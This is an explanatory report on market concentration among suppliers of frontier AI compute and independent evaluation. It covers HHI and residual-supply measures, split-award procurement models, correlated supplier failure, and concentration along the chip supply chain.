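# Concentration and competition among suppliers of frontier AI compute and independent evaluation

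## Compute, independent evaluation and measures of concentration

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of them rely on outside suppliers for the computing capacity ("compute") they need to train, test and run those models. They also allow independent evaluation, in which an organisation that the developer neither owns nor governs tests a model or the developer's safety practices. Both markets have few suppliers, and the suppliers differ greatly in how much they can do. How developers and governments divide contracts among them therefore affects price, reliability and how far outsiders can trust a claim that a model is safe.

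### What a developer buys

A compute contract usually covers accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculations (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium), along with data-centre space, electricity and the network that links the chips. Most developers rent all of this. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Google DeepMind presumably runs mostly on chips that its parent company owns.

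Chips differ in performance, so comparing totals requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The other common unit is the gigawatt, which can refer to the chips alone or to the whole data centre. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a gigawatt of chips provides about twice as much compute as a gigawatt of data centre capacity.

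These contracts are long and hard to leave. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a planned stock market listing, disclosed one with Amazon. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. If it uses less, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. Anthropic has other minimum-spend commitments like this one. Working from an earlier confidential draft, Reuters put Anthropic's planned spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, with about 80 per cent of that either non-cancellable or owed whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* repeats Reuters' figures. Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's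 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

A developer signs on those terms mostly because it wants more compute than it can get. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes passages in which Anthropic says that customer demand consistently exceeds its capacity and links its recent growth to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. With that lag, a developer that runs short of compute can do little about it right away. Of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, only $2.4 billion went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

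*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the most demanding form of independent evaluation, in which outside experts with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluator provides skilled labour, but the developer has to supply the rest, which can include the model's internals, training details, governance records and interviews with staff. Even a large team of evaluators can verify little if it has access only to the public product.

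Most third-party assessments still rest on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers who give assessors more access do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. The paper defines four levels of assurance for audits. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company tells it, and at the highest it could rule out significant deception by the company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, so "independently evaluated" can currently mean anything from a few tests on a finished model to a fairly close look at the company behind it.

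### Why the two purchases differ

Compute is partly interchangeable. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, and the company credits that software with lowering its costs and its dependence on any one supplier. A developer without such software would be slow to move between chips. Still, an hour on one chip can replace some number of hours on another, and the buyer can quickly tell whether it got what it paid for.

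Unlike additional compute, a second evaluation may test for a different danger from the first, or test for the same one and reach a different conclusion. Evaluators judge the developer that buys their services, so its interest in their work is mixed. The developer gains when an evaluator finds a flaw before release, or when a credible clean report reassures customers, insurers and investors. It loses when a report embarrasses it or delays a launch. It also has some say in which of these happens. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads the filing as an example of this ambivalence. On his reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, but wants any further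 step to bind the whole industry.

Competition among suppliers has different effects in the two markets. When cloud companies compete for a developer's business, the developer gets cheaper or earlier capacity, but when evaluators compete, it may get better evaluation or simply be able to choose the most lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A given level of concentration therefore need not be equally worrying in both markets, and the measures that follow, which economists developed for ordinary goods, fit compute better than evaluation.

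### Market share, HHI and the effective number of suppliers

A supplier's market share is its percentage of a market's total sales or capacity. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' shares, and the squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. The index ranges from near zero, when there are many tiny suppliers, to 10,000, when one supplier has the whole market.

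If three suppliers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market, the squares of their shares are 2,500, 900 and 400, and the HHI is 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives a figure that is easier to interpret, the effective number of suppliers, which is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. By this measure, the three-supplier market is as concentrated as one with about 2.6 equal-sized suppliers. In a study of concentration along the AI supply chain (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Akimitsu traces this interpretation to the economist Morris Adelman in 1969.

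The usual benchmark comes from US merger policy. Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued jointly in 2023, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Five equal firms give an HHI of 2,000 and six give 1,667, so any market with five or fewer suppliers exceeds that threshold, however evenly they share it. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. The rise equals twice the product of the merging firms' percentage shares. If the two smaller suppliers above merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200, to 5,000.

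Older writing may use the more lenient threshold of 2,500 that the 2010 guidelines set for that presumption (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market at 2,200 would have fallen below it. The 1,800 threshold is only a screen for mergers, and a market can exceed it without anyone having done anything wrong. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's caution, which applies to every HHI, that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers and that a figure for a badly defined market may not reflect any real choice buyers face.

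### Pivotal suppliers and the residual supply index

A more specific weakness of HHI, which electricity economists encountered early, is that it depends only on market shares, not on whether the market has spare capacity.

A supplier is pivotal when the others together cannot meet demand without it. The residual supply index puts a number on this:

residual supply index = (total capacity − that supplier's capacity) ÷ demand

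A supplier is pivotal when its index is below 1, meaning that buyers cannot meet demand without it. California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), from the market monitor at the operator of most of California's grid, gives a simple example. Demand is 100 megawatts, total supply is 120, and one company owns 30 of it. The others can supply only 90, so the index is 0.90 and that company is pivotal. Suppose instead that ten companies owned 12 megawatts each and demand was 110. The HHI would be 1,000, well below the American threshold, but any nine of the companies could supply only 108 megawatts, so all ten would be pivotal. If demand fell to 100, none would be pivotal, but the HHI would be the same.

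In California's electricity market, a few firms could set the price at times even though the HHI was low. After the state broke up its utilities' holdings and opened its wholesale market, the HHI was 664, equivalent to about 15 equal suppliers. In *Mitigating Market Power in Deregulated Electricity Markets*, Blumsack and Lave studied the crisis year from June 2000 to June 2001, when prices soared and parts of the state had blackouts. They found that a single firm was pivotal in 6 per cent of hours, and that three or fewer firms could have set the price about 40 per cent of the time. Such market power can also fall quickly. California ISO counted 176 hours in 2024 when the three largest suppliers were jointly pivotal in the day-ahead market, and 23 hours in 2025, after new batteries came online and demand fell.

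In the standard textbook model of a few competing firms, the average margin (price minus cost, as a fraction of price) equals the HHI, written as a fraction, divided by the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers cut back when prices rise. Newbery (2008), in *Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets*, observes that this formula fails when buyers barely respond to price. An HHI of 5,000 and an elasticity of 0.25 give a margin of 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2, or twice the price, which is impossible. If one pivotal firm faces rivals that are all producing at full capacity, its margin is instead (1 − residual supply index) ÷ elasticity. With the same elasticity, an index of 0.95 gives a margin of 0.2, or a fifth of the price, which is at least plausible.

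Researchers disagree about how well the index predicts actual prices. Newbery reports a statistically strong relationship in German data, but it accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in margins. NERA's *What does the evidence really say about the Residual Supply Index* summarises a 2011 article in which Oscar Arnedillo, a director at the consultancy, attributed the apparent link to modelling errors and called the index irrelevant to margins. The index can also miss market power. *The Model of Pivotal Oligopoly Applied to Electricity Markets* (Perekhodtsev, Lave and Blumsack, 2002) shows that prices can rise well above cost when no single firm is pivotal but two to four are jointly, even if they never collude. These findings do not affect the index's main use here, which is to calculate whether the remaining suppliers could physically cover the need if one dropped out.

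Compute resembles electricity in the ways that matter here, because demand is close to capacity and new supply takes a long time to build. But a developer can postpone a training run, whereas a grid must balance supply and demand at every moment. Also, if developers would take more compute than exists, the index falls below 1 for every supplier, even the smallest, which is accurate but not useful. A better denominator is the demand that buyers cannot postpone, such as the compute needed to serve customers they have already signed.

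Contracts also affect how residual supply should be calculated. Newbery adds capacity that a supplier has already sold on fixed terms back into the residual supply, since the supplier cannot use it to push up the price. The same reasoning applies to a developer that holds such a contract. But capacity that a rival has reserved for ten years is effectively unavailable to a newcomer, so only the uncommitted remainder should count as supply for it. If the concern is a fire or a bankruptcy rather than the price, the contract offers little protection, and the supplier's whole capacity should be excluded from the residual supply.

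### Three questions about concentration

People who say that AI compute is "concentrated" may mean any of three things, and the answers can point in opposite directions.

Concentration may refer to the market, meaning how many suppliers exist and how large each one is, or to one buyer's contracts. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) can measure both. A buyer's HHI uses shares of its spending or capacity in place of market shares, and it may differ widely from the market's. If ten equal cloud companies each served one developer exclusively, the market's HHI would be 1,000 and each developer's would be 10,000. A buyer can lower its own HHI by splitting its contracts, but not below 10,000 divided by the number of available suppliers, which is about 3,333 in a market of three.

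Different suppliers may depend on the same source further up the chain. Akimitsu puts the HHI for cloud computing at 1,410, below the American threshold, and the HHI for the advanced packaging used in AI chips at 8,100, because one firm does close to 90 per cent of that work. A developer could rent from four clouds, on four designs of chip, and still depend on that firm. The main danger is losing the supply, which would stop everyone at once. A higher price would have little effect, because packaging makes up a small part of what a finished system costs.

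Suppliers can also share a source much closer to the buyer in the supply chain. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and re-rents it to its own customers. A developer with one contract at Microsoft and another at one of those companies might be buying from the same pool twice, and might not learn this from either contract.

All three questions also apply to evaluators, but the quantities are harder to measure because expert judgement has no standard unit like the H100-equivalent. Demand for evaluation depends on how much scrutiny a law or standard requires, since developers have no inherent reason to want more. The evaluators' shared source may be the developer itself. If it gives three evaluators the same restricted version of a model for the same week, the buyer's contracts will look diversified, but all three evaluators will miss whatever the restriction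 hides.

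## How to divide a contract among suppliers of unequal capacity

Suppose a buyer needs 100 units of compute. Supplier A can provide up to 80 units at a price of 1.00 each, B up to 40 at 1.10 and C up to 15 at 1.30. Together they can supply 135 units, but none can fill the order alone, so the buyer needs a rule for dividing it. Assume at first that prices are fixed, although suppliers who know the rule will adjust their bids to it, sometimes by a lot.

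### The main allocation rules

The simplest rule is a single award, under which one supplier gets the whole contract. Bidders then have a strong reason to cut their prices, because the losers get nothing. But A can supply only 80 of the 100 units, so this buyer would have to shrink the contract or wait for A to build more capacity.

Buying from the cheapest supplier first, up to its capacity, fills the order at the lowest cost. The buyer takes all 80 of A's units, 20 of B's and none of C's, and pays 80 × 1.00 + 20 × 1.10 = 102. The HHI of its purchases is 80² + 20² = 6,800.

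A buyer that finds this split too dependent on A can cap each supplier's share. With a cap of 50 per cent, it buys 50 units from A, all 40 of B's and 10 from C. The cost rises to 107 and the HHI falls to 4,200. Some companies combine a cap with a minimum number of suppliers and a minimum share for each. *Split-Award Auctions* (Chaturvedi, Katok and Beil, 2019) explains that the cap limits the damage from one supplier's failure, the minimum number keeps enough suppliers interested in future contracts, and the minimum share avoids awards too small to be worth administering.

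The buyer can instead fix the shares by rank, announcing before anyone bids that the lowest bidder will get, say, 50 per cent, the next 30 and the third 20. Bidders find this easy to understand, but the shares don't reflect capacity. C ranks third and can supply only 15 units, so the buyer has to move the other 5 to B, which makes the division 50/35/15 and the cost 108. The shares also don't reflect the size of the price gaps, so B would get the same award whether it bid 1.01 or 1.29.

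Under a framework, the buyer approves several suppliers once and then has them compete for each order. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe a buyer of labels for canned food that chose three printers for three years. The printers competed for shares such as 50/30/20 whenever the labels changed, which happened six to twelve times a year. The smallest share was around 20 per cent, so that every printer could cover the cost of switching to a new label.

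If the compute buyer placed ten orders of 10 units each at unchanged prices, A would win the first eight and B the last two, so the split would again be 80/20/0. A framework is more useful when conditions change between orders, because a supplier can cut its price, add capacity or lose business after poor service. But suppliers have no reason to keep capacity free for orders they may not win unless the buyer pays them to under the framework.

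| Rule | Units from A / B / C | Cost | HHI | Shortfall if A fails, idle capacity available | Shortfall if A fails, idle capacity gone | Shortfall if B fails, idle capacity gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest first | 80 / 20 / 0 | 102 | 6,800 | 45 | 80 | 20 |
| 50 per cent cap | 50 / 40 / 10 | 107 | 4,200 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| Fixed shares, adjusted for capacity | 50 / 35 / 15 | 108 | 3,950 | 45 | 50 | 35 |

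### When one supplier fails

If A fails, the buyer's shortfall depends on whether B and C still have their idle capacity. If they do, they can supply 55 units in total, and the buyer is 45 units short under every rule. If they have sold it to someone else, the buyer gets only what it already had under contract with them. That is 20 units under cheapest first, a shortfall of 80, and 50 units under the cap, a shortfall of 50.

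The cap therefore secures 30 more units against A's failure for an extra 5, but only if other customers would otherwise have taken those units. It also raises the loss if B fails from 20 units to 40. If each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of failing and no idle capacity remains, splitting the contract makes losses smaller but more frequent, and the average loss is 5 units however the buyer divides the 100.

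That can still be worth paying for. A developer that, like Anthropic, spends only about a quarter of its compute budget on serving customers could keep its products running after losing half its compute if it stopped research and training, but not after losing 80 per cent.

If the buyer can call on all the idle capacity, the average loss falls to about 2.7 units (assuming suppliers fail independently), again regardless of the allocation rule. The rule also doesn't affect which suppliers are pivotal. Demand is 100 units, and the other suppliers have only 55 without A and 95 without B, so A and B are both pivotal, with residual supply indices of 0.55 and 0.95. Capping A at 50 units also makes the buyer depend on C, because A and B can then supply only 90 units between them, unless the buyer breaks its own rule. If C realises this, it can ask for much more than 1.30.

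The buyer could instead keep the 80/20/0 division and pay B and C to hold their remaining 35 units ready. At a fee of 0.10 per unit, this adds 3.50, for a total cost of 105.50, and leaves a shortfall of 45 if A fails. This is cheaper than the cap and gives slightly better protection than the cap does when idle capacity is gone, even though the HHI is still 6,800. The cap would be cheaper only if the fee exceeded about 0.14 per unit. A split helps when it reserves capacity that the buyer would otherwise lose or leads someone to build more, not simply because it lowers the HHI.

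Car makers learned in the pandemic how quickly other buyers can take unreserved capacity. According to *Better Decisions Through Science*, a feature from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, they cut their semiconductor orders, apparently assuming that they could raise them again quickly. Makers of computers, video games and mobile devices bought the capacity instead. When demand for cars returned, chip makers could not expand fast enough, and car assembly lines slowed or stopped.

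### When two suppliers fail together

A second supplier is little help if it fails at the same time as the first. For two suppliers that each fail with probability p in some period:

probability that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the suppliers always fail together. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which in this case is the amount by which the chance of a joint failure exceeds p², divided by p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

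If each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given period (p = 0.05) and failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the probability that two given suppliers both fail is 0.25 per cent, or once in 400 periods. At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, it is about 1.7 per cent, or once in 60 periods. If A and B both fail, the buyer has at most C's 15 units.

Babich, Burnetas and Ritchken (2003), in *Effects of Correlated Defaults in Supply Chains*, use an equivalent formula for suppliers that may go bankrupt. They note that when failures are rare, the chance that the second supplier fails once the first has is roughly ρ. In the example, that chance is 5 per cent if failures are independent and 33.5 per cent at ρ = 0.3. The correlation therefore matters far more than each supplier's own record. Halving each supplier's chance of failure, p, would cut the chance of joint failure to a quarter if failures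 were independent, but only to about half at ρ = 0.3.

ρ is also the harder number to estimate, because joint failures are rare. Rating agencies publish bankruptcy correlations by industry, but a compute buyer would have to estimate ρ largely from what its suppliers share, such as a power grid, a chip maker or a lender. The same formula applies to two evaluators who might overlook the same flaw, although ρ is even harder to estimate in that case.

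### A second source, stock or backup

Splitting the order in advance is only one way to prepare for a supplier's failure. *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies for Managing Supply Chain* (Tomlin, 2006) compares several ways for a firm that can buy one product from a cheap but unreliable supplier or a reliable but more expensive one.

In Tomlin's simplest case, the cheap supplier has unlimited capacity, the reliable one cannot increase its output at short notice, and the firm cares only about average cost. The firm should then do only one of three things: hold stock, buy everything from the reliable supplier, or accept the risk. If the cheap supplier's capacity is limited or the firm is averse to risk, it can be best to hold some stock and buy part of the supply from the reliable supplier. Supplier A, the cheap one here, is limited to 80 units, and a developer that could not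 survive a long outage would be averse to risk.

The choice between holding stock and using a second source depends on how long failures last as well as on total downtime. A supplier that is down 2 per cent of the time might stop for a week every year, or for ten weeks once a decade. A week's stock covers the annual stoppage, but covering the ten-week stoppage would take ten weeks' stock, most of which would sit unused for years. Tomlin finds that, for a given amount of downtime, buying from the reliable supplier becomes more attractive relative to holding stock as disruptions become rarer and longer.

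Compute buyers have less choice because nobody can store an hour of computing. The closest they can come to holding stock is to finish work early or keep spare chips.

If the reliable supplier can raise its output quickly, the firm can also wait for a failure and then move its orders to that supplier. Tomlin finds that such rerouting is often part of the best plan and can cut costs significantly. In the example, this means using B's and C's idle capacity. For the same total downtime, however, measures taken beforehand tend to be better when disruptions are rare and long. A compute buyer that expects one long outage rather than many short ones therefore has some reason to pay for capacity in advance, even before considering whether rivals will take the idle capacity.

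### How a split changes the bids

The analysis so far has held prices fixed, but in most auction models, splitting a contract makes suppliers bid less aggressively. Chaturvedi and colleagues assume that any supplier can fill any share at a constant unit cost, that each knows only its own cost, and that the buyer announces the shares by rank in advance. Under these assumptions, moving some of the award from a lower bidder to a higher one raises the buyer's expected cost for most familiar distributions of supplier costs, so the cheapest division is the one with the *highest* HHI that the buyer's rules permit. For four suppliers with unit costs drawn uniformly between 1.00 and 1.30, their formula gives an expected cost for 100 units of 112 with one winner, 118 with an equal split between two, and about 119 with a 50/40/10 split.

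They find an exception when suppliers tend to be either cheap or expensive, with few in between. Suppose four suppliers bid under a cap of one third. If the buyer gives a third each to the best three, a cheap supplier only needs to avoid coming last. If the buyer gives a third each to the best two and a sixth each to the others, cheap suppliers have a reason to aim for the top two places. In one example, this lowers the buyer's expected cost by 3.8 per cent, even though the worst bidder gets a share. Laboratory experiments in which people bid for real money broadly confirmed both results. Compute suppliers could conceivably fall into two cost groups, since some design their own accelerators and others buy Nvidia's, but a buyer would need to know a lot about their costs before relying on this.

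*Auctions for Split-Award Contracts* (Perry and Sákovics, 2004) explains why splitting a contract usually costs the buyer more. In their model, the buyer auctions a large contract and then a smaller one, which the first winner cannot also win. The second-cheapest supplier makes some profit on the smaller contract. The cheapest supplier could have had that profit by losing the first auction, so the buyer must pay it at least that much extra to take the large contract. The buyer therefore pays the expected profit on the small contract twice, once to each winner.

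Unequal capacity adds a problem that these models leave out. B and C can supply at most 55 units, so A is sure to sell 45 at any price the buyer will accept. A low price can win A another 35 units without a cap but only 5 with the 50 per cent cap, so the cap gives A much less reason to compete. A buyer that adopts the cap to reduce its dependence on A may therefore pay A more per unit.

Suppliers have even more room to raise prices when they can propose the split themselves. *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) studies two suppliers that know each other's costs and bid for both the whole contract and parts of it. The buyer takes the cheapest combination. The interesting case has diseconomies of scale, where two suppliers can share the work for less than either could do it alone.

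Suppose supplier X could do the whole job for 100 and Y for 110, but together they could do it for 90. If only one can win, X wins at about 110. Perry and Sákovics explain that when the suppliers can also bid for a split, the buyer pays Y's cost plus the saving from sharing the work, or 110 + 10 = 120. Neither supplier gains by undercutting this price. To take the whole contract, a supplier would have to bid just under 120, which would earn X about 20 or Y about 10. The split earns them 120 − 90 = 30 between them, enough to give each at least that much. The buyer therefore pays more when splitting the work lowers costs, even if the suppliers never communicate.

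*Coordination in split award auctions* (Anton and Yao, 1992) shows that suppliers can still coordinate implicitly when each supplier's costs are private. The price of a split is the sum of two offers, so either supplier can veto the split by asking a very high price for its part. The suppliers coordinate on a split price that does not vary with their actual costs. This price can be higher or lower than the price in a single-award auction, depending on how costs are distributed.

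The assumption of diseconomies of scale is reasonable for compute in a tight market, because a supplier close to full capacity faces steeply rising costs. The assumption of only two bidders matters more. A third supplier with substantial capacity could upset the coordination, though C's 15 units in the example would not be enough. A buyer that committed itself to a single award could also upset it.

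*Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009) allows for cases in which one large producer is cheaper. Low-cost suppliers then compete for the whole contract, while high-cost suppliers accept half at a common price. A split occurs only when it is efficient, and the buyer can gain from allowing it. In the paper's numerical example, the buyer's expected payment is 1.67 with a single award and 1.58 in the best case with splits allowed, but other outcomes of the same auction cost more than 1.67. The buyer can rule out those outcomes by setting a maximum price for the split.

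They also obtained actual bids for a US missile from three annual rounds, in which two contractors priced a range of ways to divide the order. In the first year, the missile's original developer offered to make the whole order for $404 million in 2005 dollars. The Defense Department gave it 86 per cent of the order and paid $500 million in total, 24 per cent more than that offer. By the third year, the developer's share had fallen to 43 per cent, and the total price varied by less than half a per cent across all the divisions offered.

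Anton and colleagues think the contractors had probably noticed that the department would pay extra for a split and were padding their bids. But prices per missile fell throughout, perhaps because both firms were gaining experience, and the evidence comes from one programme, so it is hard to say how much of the price was padding.

A buyer that diversifies against failure can also weaken competition. In the simplest version of the model by Babich and colleagues, two suppliers set prices, a buyer with known demand places orders, and either supplier may go bankrupt before delivering. If both survive, the buyer needed only one of them. Each supplier can therefore charge only for the chance that it will be the only one to survive, which is smaller when failures are correlated.

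Suppose the goods are worth 100 to the buyer and each of two suppliers fails half the time. If failures are independent, each supplier has a 25 per cent chance of being the only one to deliver, and charges 25. The buyer orders the full amount from both, and its expected profit is 75 − 50 = 25. If failures have a correlation of 0.6, each supplier's chance of being the only one to deliver falls to 10 per cent, and its price falls to 10. The buyer then gets nothing 40 per cent of the time, up from 25 per cent, but its expected profit rises to 60 − 20 = 40.

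This calculation is a poor guide for buyers of compute. It works only if suppliers can cover their costs at such prices. If each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that a given supplier is the only one to survive is 4.75 per cent, so the goods would have to be worth more than 21 times their production cost. The model also counts only the buyer's profit, while an outage at a developer or a government may harm many other people. *Competition and Diversification Effects in Supply Chains with Supplier Default Risk*, the version published in 2007, keeps the result for two suppliers but finds that a buyer with more suppliers may benefit from both competition and diversification. In the market for compute, an unusually independent supplier can probably still charge for its independence.

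### What splitting costs and what it can gain

The missile bids give some idea of how much scale can affect unit cost. In the first year, the original developer asked 45 per cent more per missile for 14 per cent of the order than for all of it, and its rival asked twice as much. Some of that gap may reflect strategy rather than cost, since a contractor can ask a high price for a share it does not want.

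Compute also loses some of its value when a buyer divides it. The models treat the product as perfectly divisible, but a training run that needs 60 units in one data centre cannot run on a 50/40/10 split, even though the split provides 100 units in total.

Each additional supplier also adds costs for contracts, security reviews and software that works on its chips. If adding C costs the buyer 3, C's 10 units effectively cost 1.60 each instead of 1.30. A larger order would spread that cost over more units, but C has only 15 to sell. A developer that has already written software for several kinds of chip, as Anthropic has, pays less to add a supplier and can make better use of a small one.

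Requiring several suppliers may also send work to bad ones. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, estimate that contractors differ substantially in performance. Suppose A fails 5 per cent of the time, but B and C each fail 15 per cent. With no idle capacity to call on, the average loss is 7 units under cheapest first and 10 under the cap. The cap still limits the damage if A fails, but the buyer pays more and receives less on average.

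The usual counterargument is that a buyer with several suppliers can bargain harder. Washington, in *A Review of the Literature*, found that competitive procurement often saved money compared with buying from a sole source. The savings were far below the 25 per cent that the former US defence secretary Robert McNamara had cited, and the costs of running a competition sometimes reduced them further. An alternative supplier gives the buyer leverage only over the work it could take on. Under the 80/20/0 division, B and C together have 35 idle units, so the buyer can credibly threaten to move only 35 of A's 80 units.

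Attracting new capacity is probably the better reason to split. Perry and Sákovics show that if suppliers face a fixed cost of taking part, a second contract can bring in a supplier that would otherwise have stayed out, and the added competition can save the buyer more than the premium. The benefit is greatest when there are few suppliers to begin with. Anton and Yao (1989) likewise conclude that a buyer may accept a split's higher price because splitting affects what suppliers invest beforehand.

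Suppose the compute buyer promises to buy 45 units at 1.20 each from a newcomer, D, which builds that much capacity as a result. The buyer takes the other 55 from A and pays 55 + 54 = 109 in total, 2 more than under the cap. The HHI of its purchases is 5,050, higher than the cap's 4,200. But B, C and D can now supply 100 units between them, so A is no longer pivotal. If A fails, the buyer can avoid a shortfall as long as B and C still have their 55 units free. If they have sold them, the buyer is 55 units short, which is worse than under the cap, so it may have to pay for a reserve as well as for the new supplier.

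## Who supplies frontier compute

A developer can divide its contracts only among existing suppliers, which themselves depend on other companies. A cloud company rents out accelerators that it buys from a chip designer such as Nvidia. The designer needs one firm to make the processor and another to supply the memory, and the two must then be joined in a step called packaging. The processor factories need machines that only one company makes.

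### From the cloud to the lithography machine

Akimitsu put most of these layers on the HHI scale in July 2026, mainly with market data for 2025.

| Layer | Leading suppliers | Combined share (per cent) | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 63 | 1,410 |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | 86 | not given |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 100 | 4,174 |
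| Leading-edge chip fabrication | plants in Taiwan | 92 | not given |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90 | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100 | 10,000 |

The cloud figure covers revenue from all cloud services, so it is only a rough guide to AI compute. It is also slightly out of date. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which uses the same research firm's data, puts the top three's share at 67 per cent for that quarter. Even if the three split that share equally, the HHI would be about 1,500.

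Electricity is the main limit on building more data centres. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008, and that a new transmission line can take four to eight years. Installing the chips is much faster. CoreWeave, the largest specialised AI cloud, started earning money from hardware about three months after receiving it in early 2025, and within weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

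Nvidia's share of accelerators depends on which chips are counted. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares the computing power that each designer shipped in the last quarter of 2025, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5 per cent of the total, and Google shipped 976,000. AMD, Amazon and Huawei each shipped between 130,000 and 230,000. These shares give an HHI of about 4,800, roughly the same as a market with two equal suppliers. Akimitsu's figure of 86 per cent for Nvidia would give an HHI of at least 7,400, but it probably leaves out most of the chips that cloud companies make for themselves.

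A rival to Nvidia needs customers as well as a good chip. According to Epoch AI, Google and Amazon considered offering AMD's accelerators on their clouds but decided against it because few customers wanted them. A rival also needs manufacturing capacity. One industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI says Google still installs large numbers of Nvidia chips because it cannot get enough of its own.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the shortage in 2025 was in memory and packaging, not in processors themselves. High-bandwidth memory is fast memory stacked beside the processor. The largest of its three makers has about 57 per cent of the market, and an HHI of 4,174 implies that the other two have about 22 and 21 per cent. When memory limits accelerator output, all three makers are pivotal, including the smallest.

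The HHI for packaging is slightly too low, because Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small suppliers that a source reports only as a group. The figure for fabrication isn't comparable, because it measures the share of a place rather than a firm. But the figure does show that nearly every buyer of accelerators depends on factories in Taiwan.

ASML is the only supplier of the machines chip makers need to add leading-edge capacity, which use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. If deliveries stopped, new factories would be affected first, while existing ones could keep operating for as long as they could maintain the machines they already have.

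Chip supply also depends on raw materials from outside the chip industry. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 9,804. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

### Why concentration rises upstream

Akimitsu begins by explaining that a cloud customer can switch providers with some effort, but a chip designer cannot skip packaging or replace it with something else. Each upstream market covers a single physical step, which often only a few firms have mastered.

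Akimitsu gives several reasons why high profits at such a step often fail to attract new firms. A newcomer must be sure of its inputs and customers before it builds a plant. The established firm can cut its prices until the newcomer gives up, and it usually has lower costs because it has learned from years of production. Akimitsu makes these arguments about refining minerals, where Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan abandoned gallium production when cheaper Chinese material appeared. The arguments seem to fit packaging and lithography too, but Akimitsu does not test them there.

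Concentration rises less evenly along the supply chain than a comparison of cloud with lithography suggests. Three firms hold 74 per cent of the market for chip-design software, which has an HHI of 2,030, while five are needed to reach 70 per cent of the market for chip-making equipment as a whole. Part of the rise also comes from the study's market definitions, which are broad for cloud and narrow for packaging. Akimitsu says that the broad definition of cloud makes the rise look smaller than it is, but it seems to do the opposite, because it lowers the figure at the downstream end. A market limited to rentals of very large accelerator clusters would probably have a higher HHI than the 1,410 for cloud.

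Several steps in the frontier compute supply chain have only one to three suppliers, and this is the finding that matters most to a buyer. Competition authorities can block a merger between cloud companies, but they can do little about this concentration because they cannot create a second maker of lithography machines. Governments that want a second maker have to use subsidies and other industrial policy, which take years to work.

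### A map of who deals with whom

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to record from public documents which companies deal with each other, which market shares don't show. They started with 36 model developers and searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for news of their partnerships, investments and other deals. They then used a language model to extract each relationship, with its type, direction and date, from more than 13,000 documents. After cleaning, the map has 4,520 organisations and about 37,500 links. Of the 50 relationships the team checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could not be checked.

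Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links. When organisations are ranked by how far upstream they are as suppliers, TSMC comes first, followed by the chip company Groq and the data-centre company Crusoe. Governments and large corporate customers rank lowest.

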